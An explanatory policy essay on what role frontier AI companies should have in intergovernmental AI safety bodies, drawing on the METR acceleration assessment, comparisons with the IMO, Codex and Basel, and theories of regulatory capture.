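# The place of frontier AI developers in intergovernmental AI safety bodies

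## Why governments need the firms, and which bodies exist

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states and whose decisions are made by their representatives. Several such bodies now deal with AI safety, or may soon, and each has to decide what role to give the companies. The companies hold most of the knowledge a government would need to write good rules for the most capable systems, but they would also have to obey those rules. A body may therefore make uninformed decisions if it excludes them, or end up making the decisions they want if it includes them.

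### What the firms know

Frontier AI developers know relevant facts about their models that governments lack, which economists call an information asymmetry. It begins with companies building most of the models. Industry developed nearly 90 percent of the world's notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The hardware is also concentrated. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a paper from the same centre, cite figures from the UN's telecommunication agency showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have none. Very few states could build a frontier model of their own to study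 how it behaves.

The companies' share of models is only a rough guide to their share of knowledge, though. Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can benchmark it, try to get dangerous answers out of it and compare it with its rivals. If the model can be downloaded, researchers can also examine its internal workings. Outsiders can do none of this with an unreleased model. Nor can they reconstruct training records, unpublished results of internal tests, or reports of incidents in which a model misbehaved on the company's own systems. The companies also employ most of the people who could interpret such material.

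Governments are currently most worried about how much AI is speeding up AI development, which is one of the facts that outsiders cannot establish alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot settle the question and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw some of that evidence from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when it examined Anthropic's internal benchmark and training data and interviewed its staff. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and Anthropic could refuse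 any request.

Anthropic could also redact evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their top-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the material could speed up other AI developers. This matters for the design of any international body, because a company that withholds facts to keep them from competitors will not disclose them in a meeting those competitors attend, whatever rights it has there.

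Small differences between a company's public and private accounts can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private numbers. The public statement was not false, but an official who had read only that statement would probably have been less concerned than METR was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's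 own early warning threshold.

The companies certainly have the records, but that does not mean they have answers they are withholding. METR found no decisive evidence about AI's role in the speed-up, and Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves. In informal polls on the company's chat system, to which METR gave little weight, some put the acceleration as high as twelvefold. Governments therefore have reason to want several competent readers of the records, and to be wary of treating any one company's interpretation as the expert view.

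Britain has as much in-house expertise as almost any government, yet it still relies on the firms. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the government's testing and research body, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter's evidence included two company figures that nobody had independently audited. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. Anthropic put the share of its research and development led by AI at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The day before the letter, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, according to *We need to draw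 a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

### Four jobs for an international body

How much of this material a body needs depends on the work states give it. That work could include assessing evidence, writing standards, checking compliance and handling incidents.

Bodies that assess evidence tell states what the science supports, for instance how capable current systems are and how fast they are improving. They need information from many developers and the skill to judge methods. They seldom need to know which company produced a given number, and information that is a few months old, or pooled so that no firm is recognisable, is often enough. Their weak point is that if companies choose which results to hand over, an assessment can mislead even though every figure in it is correct.

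Writing standards requires practical engineering knowledge of what a test measures, what it costs, and how easily a developer can game it. States might agree, for example, to require extra safeguards from any company whose progress had doubled in speed. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so the choice of method would decide whether the rule applied. The people best placed to explain that choice work for the companies, and they have the most to gain or lose from where the threshold is set.

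Checking compliance takes a different kind of knowledge again, because the checker has to establish facts about one company at one time, from records the company did not prepare for the check. The company's general expertise helps little with this, but access helps if the checker is independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and says that independence rules out holding equity in the company under review. The same post explains that access cannot simply mean publication, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

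Governments need information quickly during an incident. In late November 2026 Britain was investigating a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the country's benefits, and Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. If the attackers used a model that runs on a developer's servers, the developer's logs might confirm that inference within hours. If they downloaded the model and ran it themselves, there may be no company logs to check. A body that handles incidents therefore needs a contact at each developer who answers quickly, far more than it needs the developer's views on policy.

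### The bodies that exist in December 2026

The United Nations has gone furthest in setting up permanent institutions. On 26 August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individual experts, and the United Nations describes it as the first global scientific body on AI. The Dialogue is an annual two-day meeting where governments, industry, civil society and academics exchange practices and discuss the panel's reports, but do not negotiate or produce a treaty. The first was scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for May 2027. The General Assembly gave the process no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and support from existing organisations.

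Camelli and de Mooij, writing before the first meeting, want the Dialogue to become more than this. They propose that governments negotiate a roadmap, with a common framework for testing frontier models as its first annex. They think technology companies need to take an active part in the process, since voluntary disclosure from outside it will not be enough. But they warn that technical advantage turns into political influence, so smaller states could have to negotiate with firms as well as with other governments.

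Governments with their own technical institutes also cooperate directly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which includes Britain's, began in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union as members. The institutes use the network to compare methods of testing models, but it makes no rules for companies. They do most of their testing by agreement with the developers.

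The most ambitious current plan comes from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and he set out four guardrails on 30 November 2026. First, people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Second, developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks. Fourth, the public must have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

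The compact is still a proposal, as EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses, and no other government has to accept it. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, the plan also has to withstand pressure from the technology companies.

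American opposition is the largest obstacle. On 1 September 2026, as G20 officials gathered in North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would press them not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, points out that this tactic is effective because the United States need not argue against any particular rule if no institution exists to write one. Canada signalled that it would take the opposite position. The G20 cannot compel its members, but governments cite its agreed language when they make domestic rules. Washington has meanwhile dealt with the companies directly. Later in September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

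### Do any of them have rules for companies?

None of these bodies appears to have written rules on what a company may do inside it. The UN panel seats individuals, so companies have no place there. The Dialogue is designed to be open to industry, but in January 2026 Camelli and de Mooij were still suggesting basic arrangements for it, such as open written submissions and explicit targets for balance among participants. According to the Center on International Cooperation's brief on the private sector, present forms of participation lack the transparency that oversight requires. The brief leaves the institutional options to a second paper, which will draw on consultations with companies and others. Any rules would also have to respect the brief's point that there is no single "private sector" whose representative could speak for all the firms. Anthropic's redactions, which it aimed at its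 rivals, support this point.

Companies take part in the G20 without written terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia attended the North Carolina meeting in person, and Elon Musk joined by video, because the hosts wanted them there. The British plan is firmer about developers' obligations than about their role in making the rules. Burnham said in September that governments must take the biggest decisions over AI and not leave them to technology companies (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). In November his office asked the companies to work with the AI Security Institute on the new standards, but it published no terms for that work.

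Burnham told Parliament's Liaison Committee that the independent checkers might sit inside the AI labs (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). This would reverse the arrangement in which company experts join a public body. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, raised Anthropic's redactions and asked whether the labs would accept such principles. In reply, Burnham pointed to his conversations with them.

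### Three older bodies

International organisations in other fields have faced the same problem for decades, and three make a useful comparison. Each relies on knowledge held by the industry it affects, but they give those industries different roles.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks have to spot suspicious customers and payments, so the FATF consults them on its drafts, but only its members make the final decisions.

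The Codex Alimentarius Commission, created by the UN's food and health agencies, adopts international food standards, for example on additives and pesticide residues. Food industry associations attend its meetings as observers, who may speak and submit papers but not vote.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system, which turns internet addresses that people can read into ones that machines use. Companies that run and sell domain names help make ICANN's policy and have votes on the council that manages that work.

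ICANN is a nonprofit corporation under Californian law, not an intergovernmental body, and governments advise it through their own committee. Its record can show what happens when an industry votes on the rules for its own business. But if a treaty organisation gave firms a vote, its member states would give up the sole power to make decisions, which governments never had at ICANN.

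## What a seat consists of

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes that a core group of countries should negotiate agreements on advanced AI, with major AI companies attending as observers. What this would give the companies depends on what observers may do, which varies by body. Some bodies only let observers watch from a gallery. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, observers from industry associations have no vote either, but they submit papers, speak in debates and help to write the rules, as Hendriksen (2020) describes in *Inside the Blue Box*.

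A seat is therefore best understood as a bundle of separate rights, which a body can grant or refuse one at a time. *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2014) ranks these rights and applies the ranking to 298 bodies of 50 organisations. At the lowest level, outsiders may only observe. Above that, the body consults them or holds special meetings for them, and higher still they can make statements in its own meetings. At the top, they can vote or lodge a legal complaint. In 2010, 32 of the bodies gave some outsiders rights at the top level and 86 were closed to all outsiders. Rights often differ between bodies of the same organisation, so it means little to say that a company has a seat "at the UN".

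The same index also covers who qualifies, whether access is permanent or by invitation, and whether it rests on a treaty or on an official's decision. These details affect behaviour because, for example, a firm that speaks only when invited has a reason to avoid annoying those who invite it.

### Nine rights and five stages

A right matters more at some stages of a decision than at others. WHO's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), which governs how the World Health Organization deals with companies and other outsiders, divides standard setting into gathering information, preparing and elaborating a text, and deciding on it. Adding the choice of topic beforehand and the disputes and revisions that follow gives five stages: agenda, evidence, drafting, decision and review.

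| Right | What it lets a firm do | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| To be notified | Receive agendas and drafts in time to prepare | Agenda |
| To submit written comments | Put data and arguments before the members | Evidence, drafting |
| To attend | Hear the debate and learn where each state stands | Evidence, drafting, decision |
| To speak | Answer a question or correct an error during the debate | Evidence, drafting |
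| To propose text | Offer exact wording, or in some bodies a whole new topic | Agenda, drafting |
| To join a drafting group | Work on each sentence with the people writing the draft | Drafting |
| To vote | Help decide whether the body adopts the text | Decision |
| To block | Stop adoption alone | Decision |
| To appeal | Ask someone to reconsider a decision | Review |

The UN's Economic and Social Council separates several of these rights in its rules for non-governmental organisations (ECOSOC, 1996). All accredited organisations receive the agenda, but only those in the top category may suggest items for it. The council circulates written statements in full if they are within the limit of 2,000 words for the top category or 500 for the others. An organisation in the top category may make one oral statement, if the council approves. To propose an item to one of the council's commissions,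 it must inform the Secretary-General at least 63 days before the session.

### An invented standard

Suppose an intergovernmental body of 50 states is drafting a standard that gives developers two duties. A developer must notify the body 60 days before it starts training any model that will exceed a capability threshold, which the body defines as a score on an agreed set of tests. The developer must also submit its own test results before releasing the model. One frontier developer expects its next model to score close to the threshold.

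If the firm receives the agenda, it learns months ahead that several states want such a rule and can prepare evidence and brief its home government. Companies often lack this warning. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, surveyed manufacturers in the United States and four European countries about ISO and IEC, two private organisations that produce about 80 percent of international product standards. By the public enquiry stage, the last at which a firm could affect the content, 83 percent of the European firms but fewer than 70 percent of the American ones typically knew that a standard affecting them was coming. A firm that may also propose topics could suggest a voluntary template for safety reports, and if the body has time for only one project on frontier models that year, the mandatory standard may have to wait.

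At the evidence stage, the firm would most obviously contribute through written comments. It could use tests that no outsider has seen to show that two reasonable ways of scoring the same model put it on opposite sides of the threshold, which the body would badly need to know. It could also send only the results that make the threshold look too low. By attending the meetings, the firm would learn which states have doubts and might accept a weaker rule.

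How useful it is to speak depends on the format. In WHO's terms, participants at a hearing present their views and answer questions but do not debate, while a consultation is for exchanging views. Delegates at a hearing could ask a developer why it left out certain results, and in a consultation the developer could also ask them why they chose a particular threshold. Speaking does not guarantee that a participant's views will be recorded. In 1985 a lawyer for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) advised Codex that observers generally had no strict legal right to have their views in the report, according to FAO's *Role of Observers at Codex Meetings*.

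The firm has its best opportunity to influence a rule while it is being drafted. Nobody can measure a model's capability before training it, so the firm would be right to object that a rule about models that "will exceed" the threshold is unworkable. It might propose "that the developer expects to exceed" instead. This wording is an improvement, but it makes the duty to notify depend on the firm's own forecast. The firm might then ask for "a summary of test results" in place of "test results", with an exemption for commercially sensitive information. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest how much such an exemption could remove.

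If the firm can only propose text, it can submit these changes and members decide whether to accept them. If it sits in the drafting group, it can hear objections, revise the wording and try again, or volunteer to write the annex on test methods. It might also be content with an annex that sets no numerical threshold. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act gives industry a substantial role in shaping technical standards, and that the accuracy standard under the Act sets out metrics and methods but no minimum level of accuracy. A similar notification standard would explain how to measure capability but not what level triggers the duty to notify.

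At the decision stage, a two-thirds rule would let 34 of the 50 states adopt the standard. If five firms also had one vote each, adoption would take 37 of 55 votes, so supporters would need three more states if every firm voted against. That could defeat a close proposal but would not force changes to a popular one. A right to block is far stronger, because a single firm could stop the standard or, more likely, trade its consent for the wording it wants.

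Under consensus, anyone whose objection counts can hold up adoption, so voting and blocking are harder to distinguish. ISO and IEC limit this problem by defining consensus as the absence of sustained opposition. Büthe and Mattli note that ISO and IEC committees can overrule objections that lack a technical reason. A frontier developer could usually find a technical reason for its objection.

Once the standard is in force, the body might rule that the firm failed to give required notice. A right of appeal protects the firm if the body has misread the firm's test results, but the firm could also use an appeal to delay giving notice. If training takes three months and an appeal takes six, the firm could finish training the model without notifying the body, unless the duty to notify applies during the appeal.

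### Does only the vote matter?

Research on other standard setters suggests that firms can do harm even if they cannot vote or block decisions, at least where members decide by consensus.

The manufacturers in Büthe and Mattli's survey had no votes at ISO and IEC, where national standards bodies cast the final ballots. Asked what mattered when they succeeded in changing a standard, 73 percent of the American firms and 79 percent of the European ones rated involvement, and early involvement, as important or very important, far more than for any other reason. Firms may misjudge why they succeed, but those that took part more often also reported getting their way more often. The committees' procedure helps explain why involvement matters. They settle the scope of a standard first and the details later, and they do not reopen a settled point unless members reject the draft outright. In the invented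 case, a state that arrives for the final vote and wants to restore "will exceed" would have to get the whole draft rejected.

Lall (2015), in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence*, found a similar pattern in banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, sets rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. The Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for the largest banks, had no vote there. By November 1997, before the committee had decided to replace its existing accord, the institute was pressing it to give more recognition to banks' own risk models. The first draft of the new accord, in 1999, gave the idea a few paragraphs. The institute then worked informally with the committee's experts, and the 139-page second draft, published in 2001, set out the approach in detail. Small banks and developing countries then objected, but the committee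 changed little. The committee's impact study found that banks using the most advanced models would need up to 26.7 percent less capital, while those on the standard method would need 1.7 percent more.

Lall stresses that Basel Committee members, unlike governments in an intergovernmental body, do not answer directly to voters, so they have little reason to stop a bad draft at the last moment. Governments in intergovernmental bodies can block a rule late, and have reason to if it would hurt people at home.

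The IMO is a closer comparison, because its members are states. Hendriksen spent almost 300 hours observing its environmental meetings between 2016 and 2018. Working groups that include industry observers write most of the text, and the full committee almost always adopts it without much discussion. When he wrote, the committee's last recorded vote had been in July 2011. Industry observers changed texts with technical arguments when state delegates found the arguments convincing and did not think the issue too political. This stopped working on greenhouse gases, because governments arrived with fixed positions and no longer saw the discussion as technical. Governments might treat a notification standard as partly political and partly technical, with heads of government arguing over whether to have one at all and leaving the annex on test methods to the experts.

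Prehn (2025), a long-serving IMO delegate, doubts in *Breaking Through* that the organisation works by consensus. He argues that in practice the chair counts the delegations that have spoken and decides when a majority is large enough. One chair treated 45 in favour and 39 against as sufficient for a decision on substance, yet refused a request for debate that 18 delegations supported and seven opposed. The count sometimes includes observers, so a firm without a vote may have something close to one if the chair is sympathetic. But the chair can also leave observers out, and a formal vote, if a state calls one, excludes them.

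### The same effect without a seat

A firm may not need any of the nine rights if it can get its people or its money into the process another way. Bodies have reasons to allow this. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) draws on a survey of more than 400 non-governmental organisations and explains their influence partly as an exchange of information for access. A frontier developer with private test results has a lot of information to offer in such an exchange.

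The most direct route to a seat is a place on a national delegation. IMO members may bring whomever they like. At one meeting in 2018, Hendriksen counted 13 industry delegates among Denmark's 24 and seven among Brazil's 22, but none among Panama's six. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found that eight of the Marshall Islands' 12 representatives at a 2017 meeting worked for the private company that manages the country's ship registry (Bunker Index, 2018). Climate Home News, in *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks*, identified ten oil and gas lobbyists and more than 50 shipping employees on the participant list for talks that excluded the press.

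Each government decides what a company adviser on its delegation may do. New Zealand's *Attendance at Codex sessions* (Ministry for Primary Industries, 2024) lets industry advisers speak only when the head of delegation asks them to, bars them from voting, and requires them to promote the country's interests. Under looser rules, the imaginary firm could present "expects to exceed" as a member state's proposal, and other delegates might never learn who wrote it. When Prehn moved from an industry association's delegation to that of the Solomon Islands, he found that colleagues included him in more of the informal negotiations.

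A firm that pays for the secretariat's work on capability tests can also influence which tests the secretariat studies, even if nobody asks for a favour. WHO does not accept private companies' money, goods or services for its work on norms and standards. The UN's Dialogue on AI Governance depends on voluntary contributions, so it will also have to decide whether to accept company funding.

Lending staff raises a harder problem, because a company's employee on loan to the body might write the first draft of its documents. WHO does not accept any staff on loan from private companies. A body on frontier AI that copied this rule would be more independent but would lose some of the best available expertise.

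Hosting is a subtler form of influence. If a firm holds a workshop on capability thresholds, picks the speakers and writes the summary, and the secretariat then uses that summary as its background paper, the firm has shaped the evidence stage without submitting a comment. When WHO co-sponsors an outside meeting, it keeps the right to approve the agenda, the participants and the outcome documents.

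Former officials bring contacts, and credibility with their old colleagues. In one of Prehn's cases, IMO members could not agree on a treaty meant to stop ships carrying invasive species in their ballast water. INTERTANKO, a non-voting association of tanker owners, introduced a last-minute compromise that postponed some requirements. Its representative had previously led the American delegation. Prehn thinks this standing made the proposal possible, but that members accepted it only because the chair backed it.

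## What counts as capture

INTERTANKO's compromise changed the ballast water treaty and won tanker owners a delay on some requirements, but without it states might have had no treaty. To call this capture, someone would have to show that the association left the public worse off than it would otherwise have been.

Arguments about industry often confuse presence, access, influence and capture. A firm is present when its people are in the room, like the 13 industry delegates Denmark brought to one IMO meeting. It has access when it can reach the people who decide. It has influence when something it does changes a decision, for better or worse. Capture is influence by a regulated industry that shifts decisions away from the public interest and towards its own.

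### The definition and its tests

The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly serves them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) distinguishes a broad sense of the phrase, in which special interests capture the state whenever they affect what it does, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad sense doesn't help decide who should have a seat, because it counts every company comment that changes a decision as capture, even one that corrects a mistake.

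*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly. An industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly directs the rules, or the way officials apply them, away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that others can contest and show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

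Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the public interest is what elected majorities repeatedly choose or what a calculation of costs and benefits recommends. Neither definition is easy to apply to an intergovernmental body, where governments vote and the costs and benefits fall in different countries. A practical substitute is the purpose members wrote down before drafting began. In the invented notification standard, the purpose is for the body to learn about any model above the threshold at least 60 days before training starts. Suppose developers train ten such models in a year. If the first draft would have produced nine timely notices and the adopted text produces five, the standard has moved away from its purpose by an amount anyone can check. A critic might fairly object that the first draft would also have produced 40 false alarms, but could not make that objection without an explicit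 benchmark.

Scholars have often left out evidence of cause. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission that supervised the railroads would come to share their views. Writers have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss answer that it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter made a prediction.

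Other cases look weaker once historians check them. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters, and many writers blamed existing stations that wanted no new competitors. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, reports that historical research found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

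The requirement of intent is more debatable. Carpenter and Moss include it because an industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, by official mistake or as a by-product of good regulation, and they accept that they will miss some real cases as a result. But proof that the industry's actions caused the shift already rules out coincidence and official mistakes. Intent matters a great deal for assigning blame, but a body deciding whether to let firms into its drafting groups mostly needs to know whether they would skew the text in their favour, which they could do even if every engineer they send is sincere.

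### Weak and strong capture

Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry has made a regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it. It is strong when the public would do better with no regulation, or with a complete replacement.

Moss and Carpenter let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs and C the loss that capture causes. They treat the regulation as worth having if B − K is at least η, a cut-off that reflects how good the alternatives are. Capture is strong when B − K − C falls below η.

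Suppose the notification standard has a net benefit of 60 without capture, and the alternative is no rule, which is worth nothing. Capture would have to destroy more than 60 before states did better to scrap the standard. A loss of 20 is therefore weak capture, since the standard is still worth 40. But if the standard displaces national rules that were worth 45, the same loss is strong capture, because states have given up 45 to get 40. An international body that writes weak rules can therefore do more damage than one that writes none, if its rules lead governments to drop their own.

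Stigler's followers often concluded that the cure for capture was deregulation, which makes sense when established firms have used regulation to keep out competitors. It makes much less sense when firms have used their influence to weaken a safety rule, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, because abolishing the rule would give them more of what they wanted. Replacing the regulator may work better. The US Interior Department replaced its offshore drilling agency, the Minerals Management Service, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Carpenter and Moss suspect that strong capture is rare and that most regulation suffers from some weak capture.

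### The channels that AI policy experts describe

Much lobbying leaves no public record, so researchers have to ask people who see it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

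| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting regulation as a way to lose a race with China; offering companies' own safety policies as the model for rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, pressure through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research centres and supplying the computing power they lack |
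| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data; publicising flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to industry engineers and well-known chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |
| Information overload | 1 | Large numbers of industry comments on a US risk management framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |

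Refusing companies a seat on an international body would leave most of these channels open and might move some influence from recorded meetings to private ones.

The interviewees mostly feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Most did not think that American AI policy already reflected capture, although many worried about how much influence companies had. They also had trouble agreeing on a benchmark. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview.

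Interviews like these can identify channels, but they cannot show how often a channel works or how far it moves a decision. Agenda-setting received 15 mentions and advocacy 13, which does not show that agenda-setting is more powerful, particularly as the interviewees were responding to a list. The researchers chose people for their expertise and availability, and company staff might have described the same dinners differently. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warn that capture in international institutions may take other forms.

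### Capture by information

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes information capture, in which a participant gains control of a regulatory decision by sending far more information than its message needs. This can work even against officials who are determined to resist it.

American administrative law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives and sets no limit on length or technical detail. An agency that overlooks a detailed comment may lose in court, which gives commenters an incentive to send more. Reading the growing file takes lawyers and engineers, and groups that represent the public run short of money. As the argument becomes more technical, they also find it harder to persuade donors that it matters. Once they drop out, officials face a one-sided record and a threat of lawsuits mostly from industry. Officials may not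 give in on every point, but some of their decisions are likely to shift.

Wagner argues that capture can happen even when the dominant participants are not trying to manipulate anything. Such cases can fail Carpenter and Moss's intent requirement and still produce the same rule as deliberate capture.

Wagner's evidence includes a preliminary study of American rules on hazardous air pollutants. Industry took part in every rule-making and sent more than 76 percent of the comments. Public-interest representatives, including state and local regulators, took part in fewer than half and sent about 5 percent. Between the proposal and the final rule, the Environmental Protection Agency made on average more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it. Wagner's account predicts this pattern, but the same figures could appear if the agency's first drafts were full of errors that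 only industry engineers could spot.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments sent to US agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. The paper found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Its method could have missed some capture, though, because it counted citations, not the technical difficulty of the text, and excluded attached reports, where a flood of material would probably be.

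An intergovernmental body can usually resist information overload better than an American agency, because it can decline to answer comments and companies can seldom sue it. Giving firms a right of appeal would weaken that protection. Small delegations are still vulnerable. A 200-page annex on capability tests is a much heavier burden for a delegation of six, like Panama's at the IMO, than for the developer that wrote it. With frontier AI, however, the more common complaint so far is that companies disclose too little. The management of information, usually by withholding it, came up in nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, while overload came up in one. More recently, Anthropic's redactions to METR's report covered information that outsiders wanted but could not publish.

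### Hard cases

Suppose a developer rightly objects that "will exceed" is unworkable, and the body agrees and adopts the developer's wording, "that the developer expects to exceed". The firm caused the change and benefits from it, but this is not capture if the new wording serves the standard's purpose better, since a duty that nobody can apply serves no purpose. Moss and Carpenter make a related point about complex subjects, where decisions can appear to favour industry simply because officials pursuing the public interest need industry's information.

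A better baseline than the first draft is the text the body would have written if it had known the same facts but had not faced the firm's pressure. Knowing that capability is hard to predict, the body might have required developers to make their forecasts by a method it had approved. If the firm got that requirement removed, the resulting sentence would come from both a correct objection and an act of capture.

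**The firm asks for strict rules.** Stigler originally worried that established companies would use regulation to shut out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this kind of accusation when he called a plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei's plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calls for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing at frontier developers. It would also let governments block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

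Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that technology laws tend to favour the largest companies, because a few firms gain a lot from shaping them while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company might want the law to require what the company already does, so that its rivals have to spend money catching up.

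The main reply is that the smallest rivals are not competing to build frontier models. Another interviewee said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a single model costs billions of dollars. Parts of Amodei's plan would also slow the leading company, since a waiting period before using a much stronger model would apply first to the company that has one. Only three interviewees discussed firms using AI policy against competitors. One thought companies were not yet trying to do so because they had not successfully commercialised their products, but they since have.

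The reply is weaker over longer periods. Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a fixed threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more models as the technology improves, until it reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A rule that began as a burden on a few large companies could therefore become a barrier to entry without anyone amending it. Ball would regulate the largest developers as companies, which avoids this problem.

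Sacks's accusation is premature because capture requires a decision, and Amodei has only asked for rules. If a legislature adopted the plan, whether that was capture would depend on whether the plan burdened smaller developers more than safety required and whether Anthropic had worked for that extra burden. Wei and colleagues caution against accusations of capture while a debate is still under way. They also doubt the sincerity of some companies that make them, since a firm that wants no rules benefits if the public distrusts every proposed rule.

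**Officials already agree with the industry.** Engstrom (2013) describes theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry somehow brings regulators to think as it does. An official who has spent ten years among AI researchers may think secrecy about training methods is reasonable because all her colleagues do. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the shared opinion harmed the public and firms had deliberately spread it for their own benefit. Even if intent isn't required, the industry must have done something to cause the opinion. Paying for the conferences and research posts where officials form their views would count, but merely employing an official's friends would not.

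Past employment is poor evidence for or against capture. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a group of strong critics of corporate influence at an academic conference how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, and a large share had. The story shows how far the companies' connections reach, but also that people with such connections can remain critical. A body whose experts all share a background still has reason to recruit more widely, because they may have the same blind spots even if nobody planned it.

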